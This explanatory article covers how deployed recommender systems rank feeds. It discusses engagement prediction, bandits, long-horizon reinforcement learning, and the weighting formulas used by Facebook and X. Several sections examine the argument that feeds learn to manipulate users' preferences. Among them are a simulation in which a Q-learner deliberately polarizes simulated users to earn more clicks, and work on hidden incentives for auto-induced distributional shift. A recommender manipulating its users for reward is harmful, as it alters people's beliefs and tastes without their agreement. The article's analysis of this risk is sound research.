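# Short-sighted click prediction and long-horizon reinforcement learning in deployed recommender systems

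## How a feed is chosen and what it means to plan ahead

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular person will see from a large stock. These systems fill the home page of YouTube, the For You feeds of TikTok and X, the Explore page of Instagram and many of the playlists on Spotify. They rely mostly on records of what this user, and millions of users with similar habits, clicked, watched, liked, shared or skipped. Their operators tune them to raise some measure of engagement. Some writers on AI risk argue that the systems have therefore learned to shift users' tastes toward whatever brings in more engagement later. Critics reply that a deployed recommender predicts the next click or the next minutes of viewing and plans nothing beyond that. Much of this disagreement is about engineering, namely which measure a recommender raises and how far into the future that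 measure extends.

### From billions of posts to one screen

When someone opens Explore, Instagram has to fill a screen almost instantly from billions of posts. Running an accurate model over all of them would take far too long, so Instagram narrows them down in stages. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes each stage.

Retrieval, also called candidate generation, comes first. Several sources run in parallel, and each contributes hundreds of posts. Some sources are simple rules, such as "take what is trending". Others are learned, typically a pair of neural networks called two towers. One tower turns facts about the user into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other does the same for a post. Training moves the embeddings of users toward those of posts they engaged with. Meta computes the post embeddings ahead of time, so a request needs only a fresh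 user embedding and a quick search for the nearest posts. This is fast, but the towers cannot use features that describe the user and the post jointly, which are usually the most informative.

Ranking then takes two passes, in which a light model narrows thousands of candidates to the best 100 and a heavier model scores those. The heavier model does engagement prediction, estimating for each post the probability that this user will click, like, or ask to see less of the same. A formula that Meta calls the value model multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for "see less", and adds up the results. A final step removes or lowers posts with poor integrity scores and breaks up runs of posts by one author. What the user does next becomes training data, and Meta can retrain its ranking networks on it every hour.

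Other large services have a similar layout. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on YouTube, lists candidate generation, prediction of user behaviors, ranking and re-ranking as the usual stages of a large video recommender. X (2026) documents a comparable sequence for its For You feed, with a transformer (the type of network behind language models) making the predictions. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes Instagram as still using a funnel of sourcing, early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking. Some companies have begun to merge the stages. *UNIQUE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains retrieval and ranking together as one network and now serves several feeds in Baidu's mobile app, though it too describes industrial feeds as relying on the two-stage pipeline.

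Meta's engineers train the light ranker to predict which posts the heavy ranker will place near the top. The light ranker therefore has no separate standard for choosing posts and learns to pass along those the heavy ranker would rank highly.

### Prediction, bandits and planning

Operators care about revenue and users who stay for years, but they build their feeds around clicks and likes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a practical reason in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Operators have no good way to connect a decision about one post to its effect on such distant goals, whereas every post shown immediately yields a record of whether and how the user engaged. They therefore use engagement as a proxy for the goals they cannot measure post by post.

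The standard way to exploit those records is supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce known answers. Let x be what the system knows about the user and the moment, a the item shown, and y the outcome: 1 for a click, 0 for none. Training adjusts the model's predicted probability p(x, a) so as to minimize

loss = average over the log of −[ y · log p(x, a) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(x, a)) ]

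This loss is small when the predicted probabilities match what users did. It does not reward clicks themselves, so a model that correctly predicted that a user would ignore everything would score almost perfectly. The push toward engagement comes in the next step, when the service ranks the candidates by predicted engagement and shows the top of the list.

A contextual bandit brings the choice into the learning problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine: the learner faces several arms, does not know their payoffs, and has to find out by pulling. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied the idea to the front page of Yahoo. On each visit the algorithm receives features of the user and of the available articles, picks one article, collects a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 otherwise,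 and updates its estimates. It learns nothing about the articles it did not show. Writing π for the policy, meaning the rule that maps a situation to a choice, and r for the reward, the objective is

maximize over π: E[ r(x, π(x)) ]

where E denotes the average over visits. Since only shown articles produce feedback, the algorithm adds a bonus to articles whose payoff is still uncertain and so tries them more often. On a log of more than 33 million events it earned 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored user features.

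Li and colleagues speak of maximizing clicks "in the long run", which can mislead because they mean over a long series of separate visits. Their method of testing on logged data assumes that these visits are statistically independent. A bandit of this kind will give up a likely click today to learn more about an article, but not to make the same person more likely to come back tomorrow.

Multi-step reinforcement learning (RL) drops the assumption that visits are unconnected. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, set it out for YouTube. The state s summarizes the user: past behavior, responses to earlier recommendations, fixed attributes, the time of day. The action a is the item or the slate (the set of items) that the system shows. The reward r is the engagement that follows, and the user then moves to a new state s′ with a probability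 that depends on the action. The policy should maximize the sum of all rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

maximize over π: E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

The same idea gives a score for a single action, known as its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and V(s′) is the expected total discounted reward from the new state onward if the recommender keeps following the same policy. Because s′ depends on a, an item's value depends partly on how it changes the user's later behavior. When γ is 0, the second term disappears and the recommender is myopic, meaning that only the user's immediate reaction counts.

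### The same choice at different discount factors

Suppose two videos compete for one slot. Users in this state click video A with probability 0.30 and video B with probability 0.20. After seeing A, a user returns the next day with probability 0.50; after B, with probability 0.56. The operator counts a return as worth two clicks, and discounts it once by γ. Then

value of A = 0.30 + γ · 0.50 · 2 = 0.30 + 1.00γ

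value of B = 0.20 + γ · 0.56 · 2 = 0.20 + 1.12γ

| Discount factor γ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.76 | A |
| 0.83 | 1.13 | 1.13 | about even |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.21 | B |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.32 | B |

The lines cross where 0.10 = 0.12γ, at γ ≈ 0.83. Below that the system shows A, and above it B.

The discount factor at which B overtakes A depends on how many clicks a return visit is worth. If a return visit were worth five clicks, B would win from γ ≈ 0.33 upward. If it were worth one and a half, A would win at every discount factor, even with no discounting (γ = 1). An outsider who knows only γ therefore knows little about how a system behaves.

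The effect of γ also depends on how time is measured. Because people visit at irregular intervals, Ie and colleagues discount by elapsed time. A reward at time t₂, following a visit at time t₁, gets the weight γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c), where c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.95 and c = one day, if the return in the example came after three days, its weight would be 0.86 and B would be chosen. After four days, the weight would be 0.81 and the choice would go back to A. In another YouTube paper, *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) use a discount factor in training to make noisy estimates steadier, so a discount factor does not always express how much the operator cares about the future.

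The calculation is the same whether B brings people back by teaching them something or by ending on a cliffhanger. It is also valid only if B causes the extra returns. In real logs, the people who pick B may be those who would have come back anyway, and a model that cannot distinguish these cases will wrongly attribute their returns to B.

### Reinforcement learning and a long horizon are different things

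Using reinforcement learning doesn't imply planning ahead, or vice versa, though public debate tends to treat the two as the same claim. The Yahoo bandit is reinforcement learning because it learns from the rewards of its own actions, but its horizon is a single click. If A and B were articles in its pool, it would settle on A however long it ran.

A purely supervised model can have a horizon of weeks if its label takes weeks to arrive. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added a delayed label at Pinterest that records whether a user saves an item and then returns to it up to six days later. The model predicts this with the same kind of loss it uses for clicks. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper on delayed rewards, describes a longer horizon at Spotify, where engineers started with a general RL formulation and simplified it into a model that predicts on how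 many of the next 60 days a user will return to listen to an item. An ordinary regression trained on the label "click plus twice the return" would learn 1.30 for A and 1.32 for B, so the service would show B.

A long-horizon recommender can also be built with small changes to a short-sighted one. Ie and colleagues kept the network structure and input features of YouTube's existing short-sighted ranker, but changed what one of its outputs learned to predict, from immediate engagement to immediate engagement plus the estimated value of the user's next visit.

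A label such as 60-day return days records what happened while the existing recommender chose everything that came afterward. A model trained on it can find the best item to show now, assuming the existing recommender keeps choosing the later ones. Unlike full planning, it cannot find a sequence in which a weak item today is worth showing only because a different item follows next week. Ie and colleagues make this distinction between two of their methods. One estimates values under the current policy and then picks the highest-scoring items, which improves the policy by one step. The other, Q-learning, estimates values under the best attainable policy. The difference shrinks if a company keeps retraining the one-step method on data from its latest version, because each retraining improves the policy by another step. With enough exploration, this process converges on the same optimum.

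### What optimization pressure consists of

Optimization pressure is how strongly a system's choices are selected to raise a given measure. Two recommenders can both "optimize engagement" under very different amounts of pressure, so the term is useful only when broken down into its components.

The reward is the measure the system optimizes, such as clicks, minutes watched, a survey answer or a return visit, or more often a weighted mixture of these. Optimizing a bad measure weakly may do more damage than optimizing a harmless one strongly. The horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward the score of a recommendation made now.

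A long horizon does not by itself give a system credit for its effects on users. The bandit adds up clicks over millions of visits but treats each visitor as unaffected by the last recommendation. A system scored on predicting clicks can do better by predicting more accurately or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict. The second is an example of what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if doing so would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learning algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and *revealed* if the algorithm would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. Myopic training can keep the incentive hidden, in which case training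 does not select for the shift, though it may still happen by accident.

Components also differ in how much of the decision they control. The YouTube system of Chen and colleagues is multi-step RL, but it is one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model scores its nominations before users see anything. Suppose a far-sighted generator nominates both A and B, and a ranker that counts only clicks then puts A on top. The generator could get B the top slot only by leaving A out, and only if no other generator nominated A. A far-sighted ranker is limited too, because it cannot show a video that retrieval never found. Wu and colleagues use RL in the step that merges the predictions into one score, where it affects the order of every candidate. Their RL model is very small, with roughly ten thousand parameters, and much of its input consists of other models' predictions of short-term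 behavior.

The power of the search is the hardest component to judge from outside. It covers how many alternatives the system compares and how well it can tell them apart. With only 20 items and room for three, there are 1,140 possible slates. A real catalog has far more, and a live service has a few tens of milliseconds to choose. Ie and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that a user picks at most one item from a slate and that unpicked items don't affect what the user does later. The value of a slate can then be calculated from the values of single items. These assumptions are reasonable for video, but they rule out strategies that rely on the combination of items on a screen.

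Their simulation gives some idea of how much deeper search helps. Compared with random choice, a myopic recommender collected 4.5% more engagement per session, one-step improvement collected 8.1% more, and the better of two Q-learning variants collected 9.2% more. All three used the same greedy rule to fill slates. Most of the gain over the myopic recommender came from considering the future at all, and full planning added rather little. The simulated users were simple, so the proportions may not carry over to people.

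Recommender systems also have little influence over any one user because they predict individual behavior poorly. According to Narayanan's essay, the chance that a user engages with a given recommendation is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Across millions of users, though, the same predictions are accurate enough to determine which posts spread.

### From milliseconds to months

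A recommender system can optimize on several time scales at once, and it may be short-sighted on one but not on another. The shortest is the single request, where the service sorts a few hundred candidates by score. Frequent retraining does not lengthen this horizon. A model that Meta updates every hour on click data can follow a new interest within the hour and still value each post only by the immediate reaction to it.

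The next time scale is the session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) uses REINFORCE to train a retrieval model on the discounted sum of rewards within one session. REINFORCE is an RL method that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In estimates from logged data, the model outperformed supervised alternatives, though a supervised model trained only on items that users responded well to closed part of the gap. Chen and colleagues' generator uses a similar time scale, adding up rewards over 4 to 10 hours.

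Over days and weeks, the rewards are return visits and continued use, as in the labels from Pinterest and Spotify. These signals are infrequent, and each has many possible causes.

On the slowest time scale, a company's engineers try a change on a sample of users, compare the results with those of everyone else, and keep the change if the chosen metrics rise. Part of this cycle is automated. Meta uses Bayesian optimization, an automated method of trying out settings, to tune the weights of its value model and other parameters against a goal metric on live traffic, and a run sometimes takes more than a month. So even when a ranker predicts only the next click, the company can choose it based on what users do over weeks. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of process an outer loop. In their toy experiments, adding one was enough to reveal incentives that had been hidden in the myopic inner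 learner.

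## The case that recommenders learn to change their users

The best-known argument that feeds manipulate people comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about the danger of giving machines the wrong objective, Russell uses social media as an example of damage that has already happened. He says the feeds maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. He argues that they get more clicks by changing people's preferences to make their behavior easier to predict, instead of just learning what people like and showing them more of it. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The book lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

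A recommender would do better if its users were more predictable. Suppose a user wants to read about one of four topics on each visit, and the topic varies at random. A recommender with one slot can show the right topic a quarter of the time at best. If the user came to want the same topic on every visit, the recommender could get it right every time, even though the user would enjoy reading no more than before.

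Russell repeated the argument slightly more cautiously in the first of the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, a yearly series of radio talks, saying that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable" (quoted in New Statesman, 2021). The argument does not depend on an intelligent algorithm. In Computing's *Social media*, an article on the lectures and on alternatives to engagement-driven feeds, Russell describes the algorithms as "not very intelligent" and unaware that people have minds, and warns that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively.

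In an interview from the same period, the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell says that the way to maximize clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else". The podcast version describes the steps. The algorithm represents a person as a click history, perhaps the last thousand items and which of them the person clicked. It learns a policy that uses this history to choose the next item. A single item changes a person very little, but people interact with feeds hundreds of times a day.

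Russell claims that recommendation algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models", a qualification that retellings tend to drop. He considers the available data suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies hold the records that could settle the question. He also regards polarization as an unintended by-product, though platforms have a strong reason to leave a profitable algorithm alone.

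### What the argument assumes

The argument has five premises, and some of them depend on how far ahead the system optimizes.

| Premise | Does it need a long horizon? |
|---|---|
| What people see changes what they like | No |
| Some tastes bring in more engagement than others | No |
| The system earns reward for engagement that comes after a change in taste | Yes |
| The system can find a policy that exploits this | Yes, because it must connect later clicks to earlier recommendations |
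| Companies run such a system on real feeds | Yes, because the system in question has to be a far-sighted one |

In the Q-value formula, a user's tastes are part of the state s, so any benefit from changing them appears only in the discounted term for later rewards. A myopic recommender leaves out that term, so training does not reward it for changing the user's tastes.

Russell makes clear in the podcast that he means a policy that maximizes "the long-term rate of clicking". He compares it to planning a trip to San Francisco, which begins with getting out of a chair. Unlike the Yahoo bandit, such a learner credits today's recommendation with the same person's later clicks. Click-through, read literally, is a one-step objective, so a system that maximizes the chance of a click each time it presents an item would never give up a likely click now to make the user easier to get clicks from next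 month.

There is reasonable evidence that tastes respond to recommendations, at least in small and immediate ways. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw like or dislike cues from three music recommenders of differing accuracy, then rated songs from 1 to 9. The cues shifted the ratings, and "dislike" cues had more effect when people trusted the system. Still, people rated songs they already liked much higher than songs they disliked, and a rating given just after a cue is weak evidence of a lasting change in taste. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which people closely followed even random recommendations, which is evidence of compliance that may or may not turn into a new preference.

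There is less evidence that some tastes produce more clicks than others. Russell says that extreme users are more predictable, but he gives no measurement. A system can also get more clicks without changing anyone's preferences. If a recommender introduces someone to a channel with a hundred good videos, that person will click more later because they now know the channel exists.

Some troubling behavior doesn't require a long horizon. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that angry posts and clickbait may spread partly because of one-step incentives. A model learns that sensational language attracts immediate clicks and ranks such posts higher. They acknowledge that social networks and the supply of such content could explain the same pattern. In either case the feed exploits reactions that people already have, whereas Russell claims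 that it gives them new ones. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step, but a capable system that optimizes over many steps could try. They also note the irony that platforms became interested in long-term metrics and stronger RL partly to get rid of clickbait, since this change would supply the long horizon that the manipulation argument requires.

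### Influence, incentive and manipulation

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for several things. A recommender *influences* a user when its choices change the user's behavior, beliefs, preferences or mood, compared with what would have happened under some other way of choosing. All feeds do this to some extent. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that shape the preferences they serve, turns the comparison into a measure. Let π be the recommender's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at time t is then

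D(t) = d( expected preferences at t under π, expected preferences at t under π₀ )

where d is a measure of distance. The hard part is the choice of π₀. Carroll and colleagues list a random feed, a reverse-chronological one, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all, and each would give a different answer to how much YouTube or TikTok has changed someone.

A recommender has an *incentive* to influence its users when changing them would raise the reward, or lower the loss, that it receives in training. It may still fail to act on that incentive if it has too little data, too little training or too small a model. The incentive is also weak when recommendations barely affect people, because the system can't change them enough to improve its reward or loss much.

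*Manipulation* has no agreed definition. A workable one for recommenders is influence that a system reliably exerts because it raises the system's reward, without the user's knowing agreement. The reward condition follows what Carroll and colleagues call intent. In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how its behavior affects an objective. They do not mean that the system has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible for it. Requiring intent excludes accidents, such as a harmful video that a bandit shows while trying out uncertain options.

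The second half asks about agreement instead of covertness, which Carroll and colleagues think is probably a requirement for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy but gives guilt trips as a counterexample, since they can work on a person who sees exactly what is happening. Asking about agreement handles that case. It also does not classify as manipulation a tutoring system that uses RL to choose the order of math exercises, because the students agreed to the system changing what they believe, even though it has an incentive to do so.

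This definition does not require harm, because people disagree about which changes are harmful. Russell acknowledges this difficulty. Reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, and so do universities and cults. People who have become extremists through a feed usually endorse their new views and think their old ones were deluded.

Lawyers may reasonably want a broader definition of manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that intention can be attributed to an AI system based on its designers' intentions or its foreseeable effects, as the law does with negligence. On that view, a company could manipulate people with a feed that does no planning. Russell's thesis is narrower and more surprising because it concerns a strategy that the system learned on its own.

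### A simulated political feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested whether a learner would find such a strategy if one existed. The paper begins with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others, with separate symbols for decisions, facts about the world and rewards. At step x, the system makes a recommendation A(x) based on a state S(x), the record of how the user has responded so far, and receives a reward R(x).

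That record leaves something out. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob's friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. So the diagram needs another quantity, θ(x), for the opinions and interests that the system never observes. Since reading can change opinions, an arrow runs from each recommendation to the next value of θ, which creates the path

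A(x) → θ(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1)

A recommendation changes the user's opinions, which affect the user's response to the next recommendation and the reward it produces. Changing opinions therefore affects rewards only from the next recommendation onward. A learner that counts only R(x), the reward for the current recommendation, has no incentive to change the user's opinions, but a learner that adds up rewards over time may have one.

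Kasirzadeh and Evans call the strategy user tampering. They define it as *learnable* if the system could raise its expected reward by changing θ. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. The second definition is a useful test for the "because" in the definition of manipulation, although nobody can run it on a live platform.

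A designer can't simply remove the influence of users' opinions on the training signal, because the system learns from clicks, and clicks depend on opinions. One proposed fix is to reward the system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's original tastes, so that it gets no extra reward for changing them. But people also develop new interests on their own, and such a feed would keep serving the old ones.

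Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender receives a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 0.3 for left, 0.25 for center and 0.1 for right. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user starts at 0.2 for left, 0.4 for center and 0.2 for right.

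The rule that makes tampering possible is that whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, their probability of clicking left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor p, which averages more than 1. The probability is capped at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way, while the centrist's click probabilities don't change. The rule simplifies findings that heavy exposure to opposing views on social media can harden people's own.

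The learner uses Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this method because it provably converges on the best policy, so if the learner did not tamper, poor learning could not be the reason. The table is manageable because the state is just six counts (posts shown and posts clicked for each source), which gives about 1.9 million possible states.

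With a left-wing user, the trained system mostly shows left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of the session, which reveal the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly shows right-wing posts, although the user seldom clicks them. In the second half it switches to left-wing posts, which the user now clicks more often as a result. Right-wing users get the reverse. The centrist user, on whom polarizing has no effect, mostly gets centrist posts and so serves as a rough control. The same sequence appeared with four other users who were not included in training.

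Kasirzadeh and Evans report which sources the system chose and how many clicks it earned, but not how far opinions moved. The ceiling limits the change to a rise from 0.4 to 0.75, nearly double, for the strong users and from 0.3 to 0.75 for the moderate ones.

This result depends on how the simulated user is built, as some arithmetic with the strong left user shows. Showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks. If p is always 1.1, seven right-wing posts bring the user to the ceiling, and the session yields about 18 clicks, against 12 from left-wing posts alone. If p is 1.02, no number of right-wing posts makes up for the lost clicks within 30 steps, so the best policy is to show only left-wing posts. The break-even point is near 1.026. The outcome therefore depends on a value that Kasirzadeh and Evans set by hand and do not report; they state only that p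 averages above 1. It also depends on the horizon, since even at p = 1.1, a discount factor of 0.88 would make showing right-wing posts worse than showing only left-wing ones.

The simulation therefore supports one premise well, that a standard RL method will find the manipulative policy without being designed to if a user responds strongly enough and the reward counts later clicks. It provides little evidence on whether real users respond that strongly, or whether a learner could detect the effect among billions of posts and people whose interests shift for other reasons. The mechanism also differs from the one Russell describes, in which the recommender benefits from extreme users because they are predictable. The simulated recommender benefits because extreme users click more, and it radicalizes them by showing them content they dislike.

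Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the system with a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks with whichever has earned the most clicks per post. The alternative earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept converging on deliberate polarization even though a policy nearly as good was available. But the result also means that deliberate polarization gained the system little, so a company might not notice if that gain were missing.

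Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two papers from Facebook as evidence that platforms already use such methods. One describes a general RL platform that the company tried on notifications, and the other concerns how often to deliver a product to users. Neither shows a long-horizon system choosing the posts in a feed.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Russell seems not to have revised the argument in these years. According to the summary in getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, he gave the RL version in full in a Foresight Institute interview that was online by October 2024. In that version, the policy reshapes its environment, the user's brain, to earn more reward, and over weeks and months slightly more extreme content moves people to where they are highly predictable. Russell presents the danger as a mathematical result, namely that hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes whatever the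 objective omits to extreme values. This argument describes what a strong optimizer would do, but leaves open how strong the optimizers behind today's feeds are.

Other researchers have since stated the concern more modestly. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models people who notice that recommendations influence them and sometimes deliberately ignore them to protect their own preferences. These users are harder to change than Russell's click history. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that preferences naturally change and objects only to large or rapid shifts that a system causes, especially when they leave people worse off. It proposes a budget for influence that limits both the total shift and any single step. In its example, a recommender that optimizes for *immediate* enjoyment ends up showing more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content, so the concern no longer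 depends on a system that plans ahead.

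## The case that deployed recommenders only predict the next reaction

Russell's argument depends on the recommender being rewarded for what a person clicks on later. Critics reply that the feeds people use have no such system and rank posts separately for each request, by the expected reaction.

Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the fullest account of this position. He defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. He argues that almost every social media feed ranks posts mainly by expected engagement, because platforms have no way to trace long-term goals back to individual posts. He considers the code that calculates engagement the core of these systems, though it may be a small part of their total code.

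Narayanan also disputes the idea that these algorithms contain deep psychological insight. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but he thinks their expertise is useful mainly for designing the apps and that little of it goes into choosing posts. Ranking relies on patterns in records of behavior. He gives the example of online ads that show earwax or toenail fungus. People click on ads so rarely that the ad system counts a disgusting ad as a success if one person in a thousand clicks on it out of curiosity. It does not count the people who leave the page at once.

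### Facebook's weighted sum

In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, whose ingredients engineers set by hand. Machine learning later replaced it, and in 2018 the company introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Narayanan pieced the formula together from Facebook's public descriptions and the internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. In outline it is

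MSI(user, post) = affinity(user, author) · Σ w(t) · P(user, post, t)

The sum runs over types of interaction t, such as likes, comments and reshares. P is a learned model's estimate of the probability that this user will interact with this post in that way. Employees choose the weights w(t). Affinity adjusts the result for how close the user is to the author. MSI includes a version of the immediate reward from the Q-value formula but no term for later rewards.

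The weights strongly affect what people see. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. Suppose a user would like post A with probability 0.05 and reshare it with probability 0.002, and would like post B with probability 0.02 and reshare it with probability 0.006. With weights of 1 for a like and 30 for a reshare, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.20, so B ranks higher. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5. A then scores 0.053 and B scores 0.029, so A ranks higher, although the predictions have not changed.

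People with long-term goals choose these weights, which complicates the claim that the feed only predicts the next reaction. Facebook's stated purpose for MSI was to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands. If users engaged more with their friends' posts, the model could have learned this from the data, so a hand-set affinity adjustment is puzzling if engagement is the only aim. Narayanan interprets the adjustment as an attempt to give up some short-term engagement for greater long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm cannot measure.

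A formula made of immediate reactions can therefore include someone's beliefs about the future. One can think of each weight as

w(t) = immediate value of t + γ · expected value of what usually follows t

Two posts that draw the same comment can affect the commenter differently, but a ranker with a single weight for comments treats them alike. Predicting button presses and weighting them correctly would be enough to plan ahead perfectly if a user's future depended only on which button they pressed. The weights can reflect a general assumption, such as that people who comment tend to come back. But Russell's strategy requires identifying the particular posts that change a person's tastes, which the weights can't do.

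Facebook's staff also found the weights hard to use. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and Narayanan considers the heavy reshare weight a potential reason. After the 2020 cut, comments still counted far more than any other interaction, which he thinks probably helped divisive posts. The people in charge had a long-term purpose and full control of the formula, but the effect was roughly the opposite of what they intended.

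Few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* gives a newer list of what Facebook predicts for posts it recommends. The list includes how long someone will look at a post and whether they will share it, which are both still reactions to the post on the screen.

### X's published code

X can be checked more directly because it has published much of its ranking system. It first released code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, also by Narayanan, describes that algorithm as standard engagement prediction and says that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. X has since rebuilt the system around a transformer called Phoenix. It published the new code in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to update the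 code every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The guide to the code that X posted in May lists fifteen actions that Phoenix predicts for each post. Eleven are positive or neutral, such as liking, replying, sharing, pausing on the post and following its author. The four negative actions are marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. As with MSI, the score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities.

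The May release left out the values of the weights. X added them on August 13, according to Antipov's (2026) news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including continuous ones such as seconds of viewing. The 2023 weights in the table come from *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide by Tweet Hunter, a company that sells tools for X users.

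| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Open the conversation and stay two minutes | 10 | not listed |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | not listed | 0.004 |
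| "Not interested" | −74, shared with block and mute | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Soon after the August release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X added a note to the code to correct this. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react in a given way, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. According to Antipov, the predicted probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so it needs a large weight to matter. If a viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post, the like term adds 0.01 to the score. A report a thousand times less likely would subtract about 0.005.

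Some terms cover slightly more than the viewer's immediate reaction. The largest positive weight in 2023 was for a reply that the post's author then engages with, which depends on what another person does later. A follow happens at once but changes which posts the viewer gets from then on, so its weight of 4 serves as a crude, hand-set estimate of future value. Neither X's list nor the weights that Antipov and JOPR discuss include a prediction that the user will return the next day, stay on the app longer or develop a new interest.

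The way X computes the scores also makes planning unlikely. Phoenix scores each candidate without access to the others, so it cannot favor a post because it would work well before or after another one. X says this keeps scores consistent, because a post's score does not depend on the rest of the batch, and lets it store and reuse them. JOPR found that the service keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can build a refreshed feed from them, so the second screen may rest on predictions made before the user reacted to the first. Fixed rules applied after the sum adjust scores based on the rest of the feed, for example by lowering the scores of repeated posts from one author, but they do not learn from what users do later.

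X's ranker now relies more on involuntary reactions. Narayanan was pleased that the 2023 formula did not reward pausing on a post while scrolling, because optimizing for such pauses promotes trashy posts that people can't help looking at. The August 2026 formula rewards viewing time. At face value, two and a half seconds of viewing add as much as a 2% chance of a like, although JOPR warns that the real contributions depend on how X scales the predictions. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. These models would measure the immediate reaction more accurately without extending the horizon.

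### Who sets the weights, and what the code leaves out

As at Facebook, people decide how much weight X's predictions get. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has confirmed that the algorithm once favored replies. In the August code, a predicted reply has a weight of 20 instead of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. The higher weight rests on people's assumption that conversations between acquaintances are good for the service, not on anything the ranking model learned.

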